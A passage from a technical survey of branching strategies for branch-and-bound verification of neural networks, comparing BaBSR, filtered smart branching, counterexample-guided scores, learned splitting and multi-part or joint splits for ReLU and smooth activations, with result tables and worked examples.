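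A linear model with four features picked the faster option about 84% of the time and reduced the average solving time by 8%. Always picking the faster option would have saved about 14%. On a later version of the solver, the same model saved 3.3%, and a more complex one saved 4.5%. Berthold and Geis got nearly the same results when they retrained the models on the new version, so most of the decline came from changes in the solver.

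Their model doesn't choose individual variables or branching points, and purely smooth networks have no integer variables. The nearest equivalent in verification would be learning whether to split the ReLUs first in a network that also contains smooth operations. In the transformers Shi and colleagues tested, splitting only the ReLUs already gave nearly all of the proofs, so learning this choice could add few proofs there, though it might save time.

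## Can the choice be improved by testing candidates, using failed proofs or learning?

BaBSR and BBPS quickly estimate a score for each neuron, and the verifier splits the neuron with the best score. The verifier could choose more carefully, but Shi and colleagues point out that a slower choice leaves time for fewer splits. More careful selection therefore helps only if it saves more search time than it adds.

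### Testing a shortlist

Filtered smart branching is a cheaper relative of strong branching. It uses scores only to draw up a shortlist, then computes real bounds for the neurons on it. In a ReLU network it works as follows:

1. In each layer, pick the neuron with the highest score on a variant of BaBSR and the neuron with the highest backup score.
2. Cut each of these neurons at zero and bound both parts with a fast method, such as one pass of bound propagation.
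3. Split the neuron whose worse part has the highest bound.

The shortlist has at most two neurons per layer, however wide the layers are. For four layers of 100 neurons, this means at most 16 trial bounds, compared with up to 800 for strong branching.

The BaBSR variant in step 1 is meant to favour splits that improve both parts, and step 3 then checks with real bounds whether they do. An inaccurate score therefore does harm only if it keeps a good neuron off the shortlist.

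Li and colleagues compared this method with plain BaBSR inside α,β-CROWN, on three CIFAR-10 networks and one MNIST network, all with ReLU:

| Network | Average branches: BaBSR | Average branches: filtered | Average time: BaBSR | Average time: filtered | Median time: BaBSR | Median time: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 6 | 9.8 s | 10.3 s | 8.1 s | 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 19,768 | 25.2 s | 19.6 s | 4.4 s | 3.4 s |
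| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 34,936 | 40.7 s | 26.1 s | 3.9 s | 4.4 s |
| MNIST | 911 | 651 | 8.5 s | 8.4 s | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |

Testing candidates reduced the average number of branches on all four networks and the average time on three, but it increased the median time on three. A few hard properties dominate the averages, so computing trial bounds seems to save time when a proof needs many splits and waste it when a proof needs only a few. Using real bounds also doesn't guarantee a better result. On the power-flow benchmark, filtered smart branching proved three fewer properties than BBPS when both split only ReLUs.

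The shortlist needs a different score for sigmoid, tanh or GELU, because the BaBSR formula and the backup score both fail on smooth neurons. BBPS is the obvious replacement. α,β-CROWN already has a filter for splits of general nonlinear operations, but it is off by default.

Each candidate is a neuron paired with a branching point. Moving the point changes both parts of the split, so the verifier must compute two new bounds for every point it tries. Trying three points instead of one for each of eight neurons raises the number of trial bounds from 16 to 48.

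Whether testing candidates saves time depends on how long the verifier spends on each subproblem. Suppose it adjusts its lines for 50 rounds per subproblem, so the two parts of a split take 100 rounds, and a trial bound takes as long as one round. Then 16 trial bounds per split save time if they reduce the number of subproblems by more than 14%, and 48 save time if they reduce it by more than about a third. For smooth activations, where a good table of points already exists, trying more points seems unlikely to reduce the number of subproblems by a third.

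The verifier could also search for the point instead of trying a fixed list. Moving the cut to the right usually loosens the bound on the left part and tightens the bound on the right part, so if the left bound is looser, the cut should move left. In the tiny network with two tanh neurons, cutting [0, 4] at 2 leaves shortfalls of 0.28 on the left and 0.015 on the right. Moving the cut to 1 changes them to 0.08 and 0.12. The best cut leaves about 0.10 on each side, so two trials get close to it.

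### Scoring neurons where the proof fails

A failed bound also contains information about why it failed. In 2022, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* combined branching with relaxations that jointly constrain groups of neurons. It scored neurons by how strongly the bound depended on their constraints. Li and colleagues instead use the input at which the bound is lowest.

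This is the corner of the input box where every input with a positive coefficient in A·x + c takes its smallest allowed value and every input with a negative coefficient takes its largest. If the real network violates the property there, the property is false and the search ends. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier scores each unstable ReLU by

score = r · (height of the upper line at z* − max(0, z*)).

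Here z* is the neuron's input at that corner, and r is max(0, −a), as in BaBSR. For the neuron on [−1, 2] with coefficient −1.5, the score is 1 if z* is 0, the same as its backup score. If z* is 1.5, the upper line is only 0.17 above the ReLU and the score drops to 0.25. The backup score stays at 1 because it always uses the gap at zero, however far z* is from zero.

The notation suggests that z* comes from running the real network on the corner. In the relaxed network, errors in earlier layers could give the neuron a different input, so the score may measure the gap at slightly the wrong input.

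A neuron with a positive coefficient always scores zero. Its error comes from the lower line, which the verifier can tilt without splitting, whereas the ends of the interval fix a ReLU's upper line. To test leaving out the lower-line errors, Li and colleagues added them back into the score. On the properties that both versions solved, the average number of branches rose from 578 to 43,855 on the Base network, from 227 to 1,334 on Wide and from 9 to 976 on Deep. Across all three networks, the one-sided score needed fewer branches on 124 properties, the same number on 167 and more on one.

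They also changed the other two ingredients of the score, with these average numbers of branches:

| Version of the score | Deep | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 8 | 52,884 |
| Gap measured at the centre of the input box | 11 | 79,847 |
| Intercept of the upper line instead of the gap | 11,385 | 96,097 |
| Gradient of the real network instead of the bound's coefficient | 310,939 | 695,209 |

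The coefficient matters most. An inactive ReLU has a gradient of zero, so a score based on the real network's gradient gives it no weight, however much its relaxation loosens the bound. A tanh neuron would get almost no weight in its flat tails, where the slope is close to zero (about 0.0002 at z = 5).

On Deep, the published score needs 8 branches on average, compared with 1,699 for BaBSR. It also lowers the average on Base, but raises it on Wide, from 33,533 to 52,884, and slightly on the MNIST network. It needs no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the Wide properties, so a few very hard properties must account for the higher average.

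Filtered smart branching averages fewer branches than the counterexample score on all four networks and less time on three, but the counterexample score has the lower median time on all four. A verifier might therefore do best to use the counterexample score by default, since it is quicker to compute, and test candidates on hard properties, if it can recognize them early enough. The initial bound could help identify them, since a bound far below zero usually means a long search.

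Li and colleagues leave sigmoid for future work. Their rule that only upper-line errors count would have to change. For a smooth activation, the verifier cannot improve the chord, which is the lower line where the curve is concave and the upper line where it is convex. For tanh on [0, 4] with z* = 2, the chord is 0.46 below the curve at z*, while the verifier can move the upper tangent to touch the curve there. The neuron should therefore score 0.70 with a coefficient of +1.5 and close to zero with −1.5, the opposite of the ReLU rule. On [−4, 0], the chord is the upper line, so the effect of the coefficient's sign is reversed.

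GELU keeps the ReLU pattern on intervals that cross zero, because its upper line there is the chord. Tanh on [−4, 4] fits neither pattern. Both of its lines are tangents, but the upper one can touch the curve only at 1.11 or further right. If z* is 2, the verifier can remove the upper error completely, but if z* is 0, at least 0.41 remains. A general version of the score could use the error remaining at z* after the best permitted adjustment. This would still be an approximation, because moving a line can also change the worst input.

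The score also doesn't indicate where to cut, since ReLU neurons are always cut at zero. For a smooth neuron, the verifier could cut near z*, much as Wu and colleagues bend their sigmoid bounds at the counterexample's input.

### Learning from earlier proofs

A verifier often checks many properties of the same network, and earlier proofs may show which splits work. *Learning to Split* trains a program to pick splits in Marabou by reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from the results of its own choices. Before each split, the program receives the interval of every ReLU, several existing scores including BaBSR, the depth in the search tree and the number of neurons left to split. It then picks a ReLU to split and which side of zero to explore first.

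After the verifier finishes everything below a split, the program receives a penalty:

penalty = (splits made below this point) / (2ⁿ − 1),

where n is the number of ReLUs that were still undecided. The denominator is the largest number of splits that could have been necessary. If ten ReLUs were undecided and the search took 51 splits, the penalty is 51/1,023, or about 0.05.

This scale is hard to learn from when n is large. With 50 undecided ReLUs, even a million splits give a penalty of about one billionth, so good and bad choices near the top of the tree look almost the same. That may be one reason learning from scratch gave no overall improvement. The program instead first imitates existing rules for 5,000 splits, then practises for another 40,000. Training takes about two hours.

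The tests used ACAS Xu, a family of small ReLU networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with a limit of one hour per property. A property counts as solved if Marabou proves it or finds a counterexample. All four methods made the first three splits the same way. "Polarity" gives priority to ReLUs whose intervals are balanced around zero, and "pseudo-impact" tracks the effect of past splits, much like pseudocosts.

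| Method | Safety properties solved (of 170) | Average time | Robustness properties solved (of 2,970) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

The learned rule is the best in every column, but its lead over the strongest fixed rule is small. Compared with polarity, it saves about 79 seconds per safety property and 21 seconds per robustness property. These savings make up for the two hours of training after about 92 safety properties or 350 robustness properties, so a fixed rule is better for proving a single property.

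The abstract also reports a substantial reduction in solver iterations. This is true compared with pseudo-impact, but the learned rule needed about 5% more iterations than polarity on both sets. The averages include runs that hit the time limit, so they don't show that the learned rule's search trees were larger on the properties it solved.

Using this method on smooth networks would require a different penalty, because a smooth neuron stays open after every split, so n never falls and there is no largest possible tree. The penalty could instead be the time or number of subproblems below a split, perhaps on a logarithmic scale. The list of actions would also have to change, because this kind of learning compares a finite set of choices and a branching point can be any number in the interval. The simplest solution would be to take one point per neuron from GenBaB's table and learn only which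 neuron to split.

### Cutting one interval into more than two parts

All of these methods cut an interval in two. For a ReLU nothing else makes sense, but a smooth curve may suit three parts better. In the 2023 workshop version of GenBaB, Shi and colleagues allowed any number. In a fuller draft, Shi and colleagues mainly used three equal parts for smooth activations. A middle part [p₁, p₂] then has two split constraints, so the verifier adds

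β₁(z − p₂) + β₂(p₁ − z)

to its linear bound, with a separate nonnegative multiplier for each end.

Splitting a neuron's input range into three parts can help when one cut achieves little. On [−4, 4], the best single cut of tanh reduces the gap area from 6.60 to 3.71. Cutting into three equal parts reduces it to 0.83, because this separates the steep middle from both flat tails. Two ordinary cuts could produce the same three parts, but a rule that looks only one cut ahead would cut at zero first, and cutting one half again would still leave 2.20.

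A three-way split also takes three bound computations, while two successive cuts take four. But the verifier must commit to both cuts in advance. After an ordinary cut, one part may already be proven, or a different neuron may have become the better choice for the other part. Three-way splits that gain nothing are also worse than two-way ones, because four in a row leave 81 subproblems instead of 16.

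The later version of GenBaB went back to splitting intervals into two parts and focused on choosing a good point for the split. The same table could store two points for a three-way split, but the verifier would have to compare pairs of points, and an interval with 100 possible points has 4,950 pairs.

### Splitting several neurons together

*BernBRS* splits several neurons in one step. It is designed for backward reachability, which means finding the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. Its networks use Bernstein polynomials as activations, which are smooth, so the method already handles neurons that remain inexact after a split.

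Its neuron score is the distance between the two relaxation lines, multiplied by the size of the neuron's coefficient and by 3/4, the share of the error removed by halving a short interval. The factor of 3/4 doesn't affect the ranking of neurons, but it makes their scores comparable with the gain from cutting the input box. If one input accounts for half the width of a neuron's interval, halving that input removes about 44% of the neuron's error. If 3,072 inputs contribute equally, halving one removes only about 0.03%. The method adds up these reductions over all neurons and cuts an input only if the total exceeds the best neuron score.

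Otherwise it looks for neurons to split jointly:

1. Take the highest-scoring neurons until they account for 80% of the total score.
2. Run random inputs from the current subproblem through the network, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's input.
3. Define a central interval reaching four standard deviations either side of the mean.
4. Keep only the neurons whose central interval is less than half as wide as the full one.
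5. Separate the two tails of the first neuron. Then, with that neuron held in its central interval, separate the tails of the second, and continue through the list.

Splitting n neurons this way gives at most 2n + 1 parts. Each neuron adds two tails, and one more part has every neuron in its central interval. Cutting every neuron into three independently would give 3ⁿ parts. For ten neurons, the first method gives at most 21 parts and the second gives 59,049.

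The central subproblem narrows the intervals of all the selected neurons at once. For a neuron that adds up 100 independent inputs with equal weights, the central interval is about 23% as wide as the full interval. If the neuron's error shrinks with the square of the width, about 5% of the error remains, and the other selected neurons improve in the same way. The proof remains sound despite the use of random samples, because the tails cover everything outside the central intervals.

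If no neuron qualifies for a joint split, *BernBRS* splits the best neuron at the point where its activation switches between rising and falling, or at the midpoint if there is no such point. Sigmoid and tanh always rise, so the rule would split them at the midpoint. GELU has one turning point, at about −0.75.

The main experiment used image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters and compared *BernBRS* with an older method that splits only the input box. In 108 runs with similar time limits, the older method never certified any part of the target set. *BernBRS* certified between 2% and 85% of it on average, depending on the network and the size of the box, and did worse on larger networks. The experiment compared two complete methods that differ in both their bounds and their splits, so the joint split may account for only some of the difference.

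The joint split doesn't depend on Bernstein polynomials, so a verifier for tanh or GELU could use it with its own relaxation lines. The main obstacle is that a robustness proof must cover the tails, even though each contains only about 3 in 100,000 inputs if the values follow a bell curve. A method that measures how much of a region it has certified can leave them undecided with almost no loss. In the first neuron's tails, the split doesn't restrict the other neurons, and GenBaB would keep their old intervals. *BernBRS* recomputes the intervals in every part, and GenBaB would probably have to do the same to prove the tails quickly.
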